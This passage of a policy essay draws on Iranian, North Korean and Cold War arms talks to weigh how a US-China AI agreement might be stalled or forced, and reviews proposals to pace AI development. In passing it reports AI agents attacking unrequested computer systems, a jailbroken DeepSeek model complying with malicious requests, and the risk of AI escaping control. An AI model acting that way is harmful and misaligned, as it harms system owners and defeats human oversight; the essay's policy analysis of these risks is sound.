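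Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002. In September 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, passed a resolution that brought Iran close to referral to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. American troops had recently occupied Iraq, and Iranian officials feared an attack. On 21 October Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment "as defined by the IAEA". In return, the Europeans promised to resist American pressure for a referral. Enrichment produces fuel for power stations or, if taken further, for bombs.

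*Did Hassan Rouhani Dupe Europe in 2003?*, by Peter Jenkins, the British ambassador to the IAEA at the time, explains that the Europeans hoped the agency would define enrichment broadly enough to stop work on a plant at Isfahan. The plant would turn processed uranium ore into the gas that centrifuges enrich. But the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, chose a narrow definition that mainly covered installing and running centrifuges, so Iran could finish Isfahan without breaking the agreement.

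The Europeans needed 13 months to close the gap. In February 2004 Iran agreed to stop making centrifuge parts as well, in exchange for European help at the IAEA board's June meeting. The board criticised Iran instead, and Iran resumed making the parts. In September the board threatened to send the case to the Security Council unless Iran stopped all enrichment work by 25 November, according to MEMRI, a group that translates Middle Eastern media. Iran then agreed in Paris to a suspension that included Isfahan, where it had already made a small amount of the gas.

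Rouhani told a council of senior officials in Tehran that Iran had agreed to suspend work only where it had no technical problems, according to translated extracts in The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*. Isfahan was far from finished when the talks began, and Iran completed it "by creating a calm environment". Much as in the example of the two plants, Iran stopped the work it thought it could spare and continued the work that was holding it up. Rouhani also expected even fruitless talks to delay a referral by about a year.

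*Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani, 2005), a longer translation, includes his reason for wanting time. He said that other countries had not wanted Pakistan to have a bomb or Brazil to make its own nuclear fuel, but once both had succeeded, "the world started to work with them". He also said that Iran had never wanted a bomb and would welcome an agreement that let it make fuel. At least one of his listeners thought Iran should have kept its programme secret, so Rouhani had reason to make the suspension sound cleverer than it was.

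The Iran Primer dates the speech to mid-2005, but another copy, catalogued as Rowhani (2004), *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and the IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, is dated 1 November 2004. The earlier date fits better, because Rouhani described the European Union's ten new members, which joined in May 2004, as a change since the year before. If that date is right, he was boasting about a loophole that Iran agreed to close two weeks later, though only after it had finished the plant.

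Jenkins denies that Rouhani tricked anyone, and blames the collapse of the talks mainly on the Europeans' refusal of a March 2005 offer by Iran to enrich a limited amount of uranium under strict monitoring. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, concluded that the Europeans wanted the suspension to last indefinitely, which Iran had never accepted. Jenkins later admitted that the Europeans had misjudged Iran, recalling in Common Dreams' *US Rejected 2005 Iranian Offer Ensuring No Nuclear Weapons* (2012) that they had thought incentives and the threat of a referral would make it give in.

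In May, Iran threatened to restart its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, but it agreed to wait until August for a detailed European offer. On 1 August, four days before receiving the offer, Iran told the IAEA that it would restart the plant, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Restarts Uranium Conversion*. Iran did not urgently need the uranium gas the plant produced, since it could not yet enrich uranium on an industrial scale. Two Western diplomats thought it probably wanted to fix remaining technical problems at the plant.

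In a note circulated by the IAEA (2005), Iran accused the Europeans of "broken promises and expanded requests". The complaint had some basis, because the Europeans had hoped to turn a temporary suspension into a lasting one. Iran gained a finished plant from the first year of talks, but both sides were using the suspension to get something the other had not agreed to give.

### The interim deal of 2013

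When Iran and six major powers negotiated again in 2013, they agreed on interim limits before they began work on the main agreement. The United States wanted to prevent Iran from "using the cover of negotiations" to advance its programme, according to the White House's *First Step Understandings Regarding the Islamic Republic of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013).

Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5% and to dilute or convert its entire stock of nearly 20% material, which is much closer to bomb fuel. It could keep enriching to lower levels, but its stock of that uranium could not grow. It would install no more centrifuges and build new ones only to replace broken machines, so it could not stockpile them. It would also stop work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, the other bomb fuel. Inspectors could visit its two enrichment plants every day.

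The payments also gave Iran a reason to finish the talks. It would get about $7 billion in relief over six months, including $4.2 billion of its own oil money, paid in instalments as it kept its promises. The White House estimated that the remaining oil sanctions would cost Iran about $30 billion over the same period, so waiting was expensive. Nor could Iran use the time to expand the most dangerous parts of its programme.

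The White House was defending the deal against critics, but inspectors confirmed the main results. The IAEA (2014) found that Iran had enriched no uranium above 5% at its declared plants since the deal took effect on 20 January. By July Iran had diluted or converted all 209.1 kilograms of its 20% enriched uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014).

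The talks still ran far over their six-month limit. The IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) records that the parties extended the interim deal to November 2014 and again to the end of June 2015. They reached a final agreement in July 2015, after almost 18 months. A leader that judged Iran by its missed deadlines would have abandoned talks that went on to produce a deal.

The interim deal also let Iran keep what it had built, so it entered the final negotiations with most of its capacity intact. The Arms Control Association counted 15,420 older centrifuges at Iran's main enrichment plant, about 9,200 of them running, and 1,008 newer machines.

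### North Korea's freeze, 1994 to 2002

In 1994 North Korea removed fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon containing 20–30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four to six bombs at about five kilograms each, and came close to war with the United States. The two countries settled the crisis that October with the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut down the reactor and the plant that separated plutonium from its fuel, and stopped building two much larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two power reactors less suited to making bomb fuel, and would supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until they were ready. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* sets out the terms.

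IAEA inspectors watched the frozen sites for eight years. Elsewhere, North Korea continued to develop missiles and fired one over Japan in 1998. It also worked secretly on enriching uranium, which gave it a second route to a bomb that did not depend on the frozen sites. American officials said the enrichment work violated the agreement, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*.

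It is unclear whether North Korea meant to cheat from the start. The CIA thought in 2002 that the centrifuge programme had begun about two years earlier. But *Beyond the Agreed Framework* (Sokolski, 2002) cites a Japanese double agent who said that Pakistani engineers had begun helping with it in 1994. If the agent was right, North Korea started the programme in the same year it signed the freeze. The CIA's later date would suggest that North Korea may have wanted insurance in case America did not deliver what it had promised. The consortium was to finish the first reactor in 2003 but did not pour its concrete until August 2002, partly because Congress had refused money for parts of the deal.

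In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of pursuing uranium enrichment, and the agreement collapsed within three months. The consortium stopped delivering oil in November, North Korea announced in December that it would restart its plants, and it expelled the inspectors at the end of the year. John Bolton, an American official who had always opposed the agreement, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for".

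The freeze had been easy to reverse because the plutonium was still in the country. North Korean officials told visiting Americans that they had processed all 8,000 stored fuel rods by the end of June 2003, according to a presentation published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS 2005). Under the Agreed Framework, the fuel was to leave the country only once important parts for the first new reactor arrived, but they never did.

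Even so, the freeze greatly slowed the programme. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory who had toured Yongbyon, estimates in *Lessons Learned from the North Korean Nuclear Crises* (2010) that without limits North Korea could have had a hundred or more weapons by then, instead of four to eight. His estimate assumes that North Korea would have finished both large reactors, which is doubtful because its economy was collapsing in the 1990s. A more cautious calculation leaves them out. The small reactor could make about six kilograms of plutonium a year, or 48 kilograms in eight years. With the plutonium in the stored fuel, that would have been enough for about 15 bombs by the end of 2002.

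Some of the delay was permanent. Equipment for making reactor fuel corroded while it stood idle, and North Korea never completed either large reactor.

Henry Sokolski, a critic of the agreement, argued in 2002 that the freeze was worth little because enrichment might give North Korea as many as 30 weapons before 2009. That forecast was much too high. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that North Korea had enough material for four to six weapons in 2008. But Sokolski was right that enrichment was the long-run danger. By the end of 2020 North Korea had material for about 45 weapons. Its plutonium was enough for only five to ten of them, and nearly all the rest of the material was enriched uranium.

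### Telling stalling from slow bargaining

The most obvious warning sign is work that the agreed limits do not cover, but a sincere government may also continue such work. It is more suspicious if it removes the programme's main obstacle, as Iran's visible and legal work at Isfahan did. It is more suspicious still if the government hides it, as North Korea did when it denied its enrichment programme for years. In 2014 the limits left Iran far less useful work to do.

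A rival's response to interim limits is better evidence, provided the limits restrict work on its main obstacle. Suppose 60% of sincere governments would accept such limits, but only 10% of stalling ones would. If the leader initially thought the rival was 40% likely to be sincere, acceptance would raise that to 80% and refusal would lower it to 23%. Sincere governments sometimes refuse because they fear that a temporary limit will become permanent. North Korea's acceptance in 1994 was weaker evidence than Iran's in 2013, because North Korea had, or soon found, another route to a bomb.

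A leader can also watch whether the rival's demands change when time runs out, because a stalling government needs a new reason not to sign each time the other side meets its previous condition. Iran insisted throughout 2003 to 2005 that it would keep some enrichment, which suggests its position was sincere even though it took advantage of the delay.

The Iran nuclear talks of 2021 and 2022 looked more like stalling. Iran International, a broadcaster hostile to the Iranian government, reported that after almost 16 months Iran seemed to want further concessions on a text that the United States considered final. It also reported that critics accused Iran of dragging out the talks while it expanded its nuclear programme, which no interim cap limited. But the United States had abandoned the previous agreement in 2018, so Iran would have wanted stronger guarantees even if it was negotiating sincerely.

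### Remedies and what they cost

Deadlines make delay risky for the lagging side. The IAEA board's deadline of 25 November 2004 helped get Isfahan included in Iran's suspension. A deadline works only if the lagging side believes the threat behind it, and a leader that carries out the threat may end talks that were about to succeed. A leader that extends the deadline, as the powers negotiating with Iran did twice in 2014, needs some other protection while the talks continue.

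Interim caps limit what a rival can gain during talks, but they take time to negotiate and leave in place whatever the rival has already built. The leader must also know what the rival most needs to do next. In 1994, American negotiators were right that plutonium was the immediate danger, but North Korea got around the freeze by pursuing uranium enrichment.

**Delivering benefits in stages** gives the rival a reason to keep its promises. But any delay gives it a grievance or an excuse, as the late reactors did for North Korea. Benefits that the leader can easily withdraw are also worth less to the rival, so it will offer less in return.

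**A condition for ending the suspension** could also have helped in 2003. Jenkins regrets that nobody tied Iran's suspension to the completion of the IAEA's investigation, which would have given both sides a definite end point. But such investigations can be slow; the agency expected to need three or four years in North Korea.

### Whether China would use AI talks this way

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the fullest case that a lagging state would use talks to gain time. In it, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Joe Biden's National Security Council, argues that Beijing sees AI safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is a 2024 meeting where the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks and China sent diplomats who complained about American chip controls.

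Other critics had made similar arguments after Biden met Xi in November 2023. Gordon Chang of the Gatestone Institute told Fox News that nobody could enforce an agreement and that China would catch up while giving little in return. He also thought American companies would cite the agreement as proof that they could safely cooperate with China, and that technology would then flow there. Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies said that the United States lacked the leverage to police a deal.

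Chang at least identifies what China might gain. The talks so far have delayed very little, since American companies have kept working and the United States has kept adding chip controls. Delay would become valuable to China if the United States paused its work or held back new controls to protect the talks. If China needs seven to nine months to catch a stopped leader, each month of talks during an American pause would give it more than a tenth of the time it needs. Even a Chinese government that entered the talks sincerely would then be tempted to bargain slowly.

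The 2024 meeting is weak evidence of stalling. A government trying to gain time would have done better to send experts, sound interested and propose more meetings. China's diplomats instead raised their main grievance at once, much as Kato raised the Pacific bases in 1921. This supports McGuire's narrower claim that China cared more about chips than about the risks on the American agenda.

It is also unclear whether Beijing thinks delay would help it. McGuire writes that China believes it can close an eight-month gap, but also that it is driven mainly by fear of falling further behind. A government with that fear would want a quick agreement, unless it expected the talks to slow the United States or loosen the controls. McGuire also expects Chinese production of AI computing power in 2026 to be only about 2% of what American firms have, which suggests that delay could hurt China. Chinese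 commentators sound more confident, but that does not show what Chinese leaders privately expect.

McGuire also reports that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. This is a reason to expect hard bargaining, but it suggests that the strategists see talks mainly as a tool of the leading power.

No one has yet offered China interim limits on AI development, so how it would respond is unknown. The Iranian and North Korean cases suggest that a useful offer would have to cover more than large training runs. A freeze on those alone would leave China free to work on its main obstacle, the shortage of chips, and to resume training later with more chips. A freeze that also covered new chips and data centres would be a better test of Beijing's intentions, but the United States would probably have to accept the same limits on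 its own, much larger, construction programme.

The form of any reward also affects how easily Washington could withdraw it. If Washington rewarded Chinese restraint by selling advanced chips, it could stop future shipments but not take back chips already delivered. Access to rented chips in data centres outside China would be easier to cut off, but China would value it less for that reason and might prefer to keep building its own.

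Some advocates of an agreement do not see catching up as an abuse of it. Kokotajlo's plan, as he explained to 80,000 Hours, deliberately lets other countries and companies reach the frontier because he considers a monopoly on advanced AI dangerous. The leader would still lose if China caught up during the talks and then refused to sign.

A leader can stall too if its advantage is growing. In the example from the introduction, suppose the leader gains 5 points a month and the follower 3. A year of talks without limits would widen the gap from 30 points to 54. The leader could attend every meeting, agree to hotlines and exchanges of experts, and put off any discussion of limits until its position was stronger. The current American approach, a dialogue with no limits on offer, would be hard to tell from this tactic. McGuire's advice to hold a narrow dialogue while the lead grows to 18 or 24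 months would look like stalling to Beijing.

American officials may sincerely believe that limits would be unsafe for now, just as Iranian officials may have sincerely wanted an agreement while they finished the Isfahan plant. China and the United States could also both expect to benefit from delay, China because it thinks it is catching up and the United States because it thinks it is pulling away. In that case neither would be in a hurry to conclude the talks.

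## Negotiating while advancing at full speed

Some governments keep building during talks because they think it is the quickest way to an agreement. They expect a country that is behind to accept limits only once it sees that it cannot catch up, so they think a pause would delay a deal by giving that country hope of catching up.

To use invented numbers, suppose the follower values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0, and an agreement that leaves it in second place at 40. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, racing is worth 50 to it, so it refuses to sign. If the leader's progress cuts that chance to 30%, signing becomes the better choice. But the leader may use its larger lead to demand a freeze that leaves the follower further behind. If the follower values that agreement at only 25, it will refuse again. Progress makes the follower more willing to sign only if it reduces the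 value of racing by more than it reduces the value of the agreement on offer.

The United States kept building weapons during two long negotiations with the Soviet Union. One led to a ban on a whole class of missiles, but the agreement from the other left out the new weapon that most worried arms controllers.

### Multiple warheads and the SALT talks

In August 1968 the United States began testing missiles that could each release several warheads aimed at different targets. This technology, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), let a country multiply its warheads without building more missiles. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study that draws on congressional testimony, finds that the original aim was to hit more targets, although Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, defended MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences.

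A ban on MIRVs could be verified only if it came before countries finished testing them. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once testing was over, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or three. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), tried to get a ban in time. In 1969 Smith proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop where they were, with no new launchers, no missile defences and no MIRVs. He warned that an agreement covering only some weapons would push the arms race into the others. President Richard Nixon did not let him present the plan, so it is unknown whether Moscow would have accepted it.

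In April 1970, shortly before the talks resumed in Vienna, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a mutual halt to the deployment of new strategic weapons. In the Congressional Record (1970), Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, stressed the word "mutually", and the Democratic leadership backed a freeze "with proper verification" and warned that deploying new weapons would complicate the talks. The negotiators met again on 16 April. The next day the Air Force lowered its first Minuteman III, a missile with three warheads, into a silo in North Dakota. The missile went on alert in August, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center.

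Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, offered a ban on MIRVs that spring, but they designed it for Moscow to refuse. It required inspectors on Soviet soil and would have banned testing and deployment but not production, which suited the United States because it had almost finished its tests. The equally self-serving Soviet reply would have banned production and deployment but allowed the tests that the Soviet Union had yet to carry out. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled Kissinger joking that it was clever of the Soviets to propose banning something only the Americans had, according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009).

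The interim agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, as Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too.

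He was right about the total, but the Soviet Union soon overtook the United States in warheads on land-based missiles. It tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them in 1974. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, uses Soviet archives to show that by 1978–79 the Soviet Union had almost 500 missiles with more than 3,000 independently aimed warheads. The American land-based force had about 2,200 warheads. Smith's agency had warned in 1969 that 400 large Soviet missiles might carry 3,200 warheads, and it expected the technology to be ready by 1978.

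American planners came to fear that these warheads could destroy most of their own land-based missiles in a surprise attack. They greatly overrated the danger. Podvig finds that Soviet missiles were much less accurate than American intelligence believed, and that even in 1991 they had only just reached the capability it had attributed to them a decade earlier. But the fear helped start a large American build-up and turned many Americans against arms control.

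In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". He was not being entirely candid, since he had sent Nixon a memo in July 1970 about the threat that Soviet MIRVs would pose to American missiles. He also had a serious reason for going ahead. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year while the United States was adding none, and MIRVs were the main American counterweight. That was a good argument against giving them up without a Soviet concession, but a weaker one against Smith's plan, which would also have stopped the Soviet build-up.

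### What the lead in MIRVs bought

The United States led the Soviet Union by about four years in deploying MIRVs but got no limit on Soviet MIRVs while that lead lasted. In May 1973 Kissinger proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had deployed. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, flatly refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". By early 1974, Kieninger writes, the administration had "nothing left to offer". Kissinger even considered giving up a new bomber or a new class of submarine to get Soviet concessions.

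That November, as Soviet missiles with MIRVs were entering service, Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to 1,320 of them. Neither country had that many, so both could keep building. The Soviet Union had refused an earlier limit that would have kept it behind, but it accepted this one, which left it room to catch up.

The same talks offer a better example for those who favour continuing. The United States was building a missile defence system called Safeguard, which survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. The Soviet Union wanted to limit such systems and in December 1970 formally proposed an agreement on defences alone, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Nixon held out for limits on offensive missiles too, and in spring 1971 Moscow gave way. The resulting treaty allowed each country 200 interceptors, later 100, according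 to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Nixon had planned 12 Safeguard sites but accepted a limit of two.

Continuing to build Safeguard therefore probably helped to get the launcher freeze, because Nixon was prepared to stop most of the programme in return. But he was never willing to stop MIRVs. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who advised the government at the time, as saying that the United States did not seriously consider giving them up even after the 1972 treaty had removed the threat of large Soviet defences.

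### NATO's 572 missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO had no comparable land-based missile there. On 12 December 1979 its ministers agreed to deploy 572 American missiles and, at the same time, to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. Their communiqué (NATO 1979) cited the "continuing momentum" of the build-up by the Soviet Union and its allies.

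NATO planned to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, starting four years later unless the two sides reached an agreement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. NATO said it was willing to "halt, modify or reverse" the deployment in return for a concrete agreement, according to the European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019). Some officials were less committed to this offer than others. A planning paper in the British archives described arms control as a complement to the new missiles, not a substitute for them.

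Even before the ministers voted, the threat led Brezhnev to offer to stop at 120 SS-20s if NATO dropped its plan. But Soviet leaders saw the ministers' decision as a dangerous escalation, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Some in Moscow described it as the "last drop" that left them with nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan. The Soviet Union invaded two weeks after the decision.

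Formal talks began in November 1981. President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and older missiles of similar range. Some American officials liked this "zero option" because they expected Moscow to reject it, which it did. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise that would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and barred the Pershing II, but both governments rejected it.

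The first cruise missiles reached Britain in November 1983. On 22 November the Bundestag approved deployment in West Germany, and the Soviet negotiators walked out the next day. They said they would return only if NATO removed the missiles. NATO continued to deploy them, but in January 1985 the Soviet Union agreed to resume talks anyway, and negotiators met again in March.

In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The ban lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

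### Why Moscow traded the SS-20

NATO had offered from the start, in public and on a known date, to give up its missiles. Reagan may at first have meant the Soviets to refuse his zero option, as Nixon had with his proposed ban on MIRVs, but its terms were simple and treated both countries' missiles alike. When Gorbachev accepted the idea in 1987, the United States could hardly withdraw it. No Soviet leader could have accepted Nixon's offer without staying permanently behind.

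The weapons were also easier to count. A Pershing II is large, and a crew can crush or burn it in front of inspectors. Because the treaty banned the whole class, a single missile would be a violation, so inspectors did not have to work out whether a country had 90 or 100. The number of MIRVs on a missile was much harder, though not impossible, to check. A treaty signed in 1991 let inspectors look under missiles' nose cones. The main obstacle in 1970 had been the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors, which Nixon and Kissinger had counted on.

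Gorbachev removed that obstacle. He came to power in March 1985 with a failing economy and wanted to spend less on arms. He dropped the Soviet demand that British and French missiles count against the American total. In February 1987 he also stopped insisting that any deal limit Reagan's missile defence programme. Moscow had agreed to return to the talks before he took office, so NATO's firmness probably explains the return. It explains the treaty less well, because NATO's missile deployment had brought no concessions of that size from his predecessors.

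The case is also hard to use as an argument that a leader should race ahead, because NATO was the follower in this class of weapon. The Soviet Union had hundreds of modern missiles aimed at Western Europe, and NATO built its own partly to have something to trade. Moscow gave up the larger arsenal to get rid of missiles that could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, not because it despaired of catching up. A Chinese strategist could fairly conclude that China should build more computing capacity before it negotiates.

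The treaty also took eight years. When NATO refused Brezhnev's freeze at 120 SS-20s, it accepted the risk of facing many more, and by 1987 the Soviet Union had deployed just over 400. NATO could tolerate the wait because neither side's missiles were likely to make the other's useless, but the leading AI power could not safely assume the same about AI.

### Maximum pressure on China

McGuire makes the most developed case for applying this approach to AI. He sees three ways to get a serious agreement. The United States could loosen its chip controls, let China catch up and hope it behaves. It could wait for an AI disaster that frightens both governments, as the Cuban missile crisis did. He recommends the third way, in which the United States keeps safety talks narrow while applying "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes in its chip controls and widening its lead from eight months to 18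 or 24.

McGuire expects a larger American lead to change China's calculation in two ways. Beijing would fear American AI enough to want even modest limits on it. It would also be more likely to keep its promises, because better American systems could detect cheating and help to punish it. His argument relies heavily on this second claim, since he thinks nobody could verify an agreement now.

American officials and companies have made similar claims. Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States and China could set up a protocol on AI safety only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios's *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Anthropic argued the same week that engagement with China works best when the American lead is large. It thought tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

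The dialogue that followed is weak support for Bessent. It has produced no limits on AI development, and McGuire himself writes that China had long wanted such a dialogue, so China would not have needed pressure to agree to it.

The early nuclear age is a harder test of the theory. In the early 1960s the United States had about ten times as many long-range bombers and missiles as the Soviet Union, a far more decisive lead than it has in AI today. Yet the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, because a freeze would have made its disadvantage permanent. According to Kieninger, Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after reaching parity, and they kept building missiles until they reached it. The two 1963 agreements that McGuire cites, a hotline and a partial test ban, followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and left the American lead in place.

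McGuire could reply that the Soviet Union refused because it believed it could catch up, and that chip controls would convince China that it could not catch up. The Soviet Union could make its own missiles, whereas China cannot yet make the most advanced chips in quantity. But the controls may not change the balance much. Anthropic cites a study projecting that the United States will have about 11 times China's compute if it tightens the controls. That is not far above Parrack's estimate of the current ratio, which is nine times, although the two figures may not cover the same things.

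Chinese strategists may also have drawn the opposite lesson from the Cold War. McGuire reports that some of them believe Soviet concessions in arms talks weakened the country and contributed to its decline. The INF Treaty, under which Moscow destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Washington, is an obvious example of what they would want to avoid. They may therefore see American pressure as the start of a collapse, even if Americans see it as a way to reach a fair agreement.

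### How long the pressure would take

Even if a lead of 18 or 24 months would bring China to terms, the United States would need time to build it. A calendar lag can grow by at most one month per month, which is what happens if the follower stands still. If the follower moves at a fraction *f* of the speed at which the leader covered the same ground, the lag grows by 1 − *f* months each month. Starting from eight months, it would reach McGuire's targets after:

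| Follower's speed, as a fraction of the leader's over the same ground | Time to an 18-month lag | Time to a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1/4 | 13 months | 21 months |
| 1/2 | 20 months | 32 months |
| 3/4 | 40 months | 64 months |

The average lag of open-weight models is a rough proxy for China's lag. It has recently stayed about the same, which suggests that Chinese companies are moving at close to full speed. If new controls halved that speed at once, the lead would reach 18 months in the summer of 2028, but in practice controls work more slowly.

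American progress also gives China more to copy. A leader that wants to widen the gap by going faster has to stop its discoveries from leaking. NATO did not have this problem, because deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany did not help the Soviet Union improve its SS-20s.

These delays matter because an agreement on AI is supposed to take effect before the most dangerous systems exist. In Gan's main scenario, a leader at full speed needs 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If progress is close to that fast, the United States might build the systems it wants to limit before China feels enough pressure to discuss them.

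### What the United States could offer in return

NATO could promise to reverse its deployment because that meant shipping missiles home and destroying them. A developer that deletes an AI model gives up far less, because it could soon train another. A more capable model is more like a tested MIRV, because other countries may be able to see the large training run that produces it, but afterwards it is a set of files that a company can copy and hide.

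That makes AI progress a poor bargaining chip once the advance has been made. The United States could still offer to forgo its next advance, as Smith wanted to do with MIRVs while they were being tested. Such an offer is worth much more before the training run than after it. By summer 1970, the Soviet Union would no longer consider a ban that covered only testing, because the Americans had finished their tests.

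Chip controls are easier to trade than AI models. The government can publish their terms and change them without asking AI companies to give anything up. China often complains about the controls, so it would probably offer something to have them loosened. In these respects they resemble the Pershing II more closely than any American AI model does. NATO's example suggests that Washington should tighten the controls and state the condition for loosening them, such as inspected limits on Chinese training runs.

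McGuire wants to keep the controls out of the talks, with good reason, since more chips would help China catch up. But if nothing China does can ease the controls, they slow it down without giving it a reason to accept limits. The United States would then have to offer limits on its own AI instead, which is what McGuire expects China to want once it is far enough behind. This raises the commitment problem again, because an American government with a two-year lead might no longer agree to that. Nixon and Kissinger, for example, used their lead in MIRVs to ask for more.

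Washington could reduce this problem by stating in advance what terms it would accept. For example, it could promise to stop training larger models on a set date if China accepted inspectors before then. NATO's 1979 dual-track decision had that form. As of early December 2026, the United States has tightened chip controls but has made no comparable offer.

### The danger in the advance itself

A leader that races ahead to force an agreement on AI safety may cause the disaster that the agreement is meant to prevent, because a more capable AI system could escape the control of the country that built it. Neither Cold War case included this kind of risk. A missile in a depot mainly threatens the other side. MIRVs made a crisis more dangerous by rewarding whoever struck first, but they could do no damage unless somebody launched them.

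Anthropic answers that a close race is dangerous too. If Chinese companies are right behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also says that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common method of getting round models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but CAISI is a government agency.

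The argument supports a large lead, but it does not show that the leader should build one by going as fast as it can. A government can widen its lead by holding the follower back or by advancing faster itself, but only advancing faster makes systems that might escape control arrive sooner. McGuire relies mostly on holding the follower back. Tighter chip controls and better protection against theft would be compatible with slower American progress, although China would still object to them. These measures would do more for safety if American companies used the extra months for testing. If the companies kept going at full speed, they would reach the most dangerous systems just as soon as they would without the measures, with China further behind.

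## Slowing down without stopping

A government that wants to keep most of its lead could slow its AI companies down instead of stopping them. The idea spread in July 2026, when AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as the AI Futures Project quotes the letter. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,100 people signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief.

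### Amodei's plan and his case against a pause

Amodei did ask for that in September. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now thinks they can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

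His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.
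- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can check compliance.

Evaluators would make a company's promise to slow down easier to believe, though they would not slow anything by themselves. Amodei returned to the plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and described the third step as working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He opposes a full pause because he considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first, and does not want to give up AI's benefits. He also thinks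 companies can build powerful AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects to a pause on the more practical ground that a country that halts will later have to resume from a worse position. Leicht prefers pacing but complains that nobody knows what the word means, so its supporters and opponents often argue about different policies.

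The AI Futures Project would start with a pause. Its researcher Eli Lifland responded to Amodei the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race whatever happens, his fallback is pacing, in which the United States resumes research but goes as slowly as it can without losing.

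Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, a country with a lead of several months and a large advantage in compute might get most of that time by slowing down on its own. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, which no unilateral slowdown could provide.

### Waiting periods

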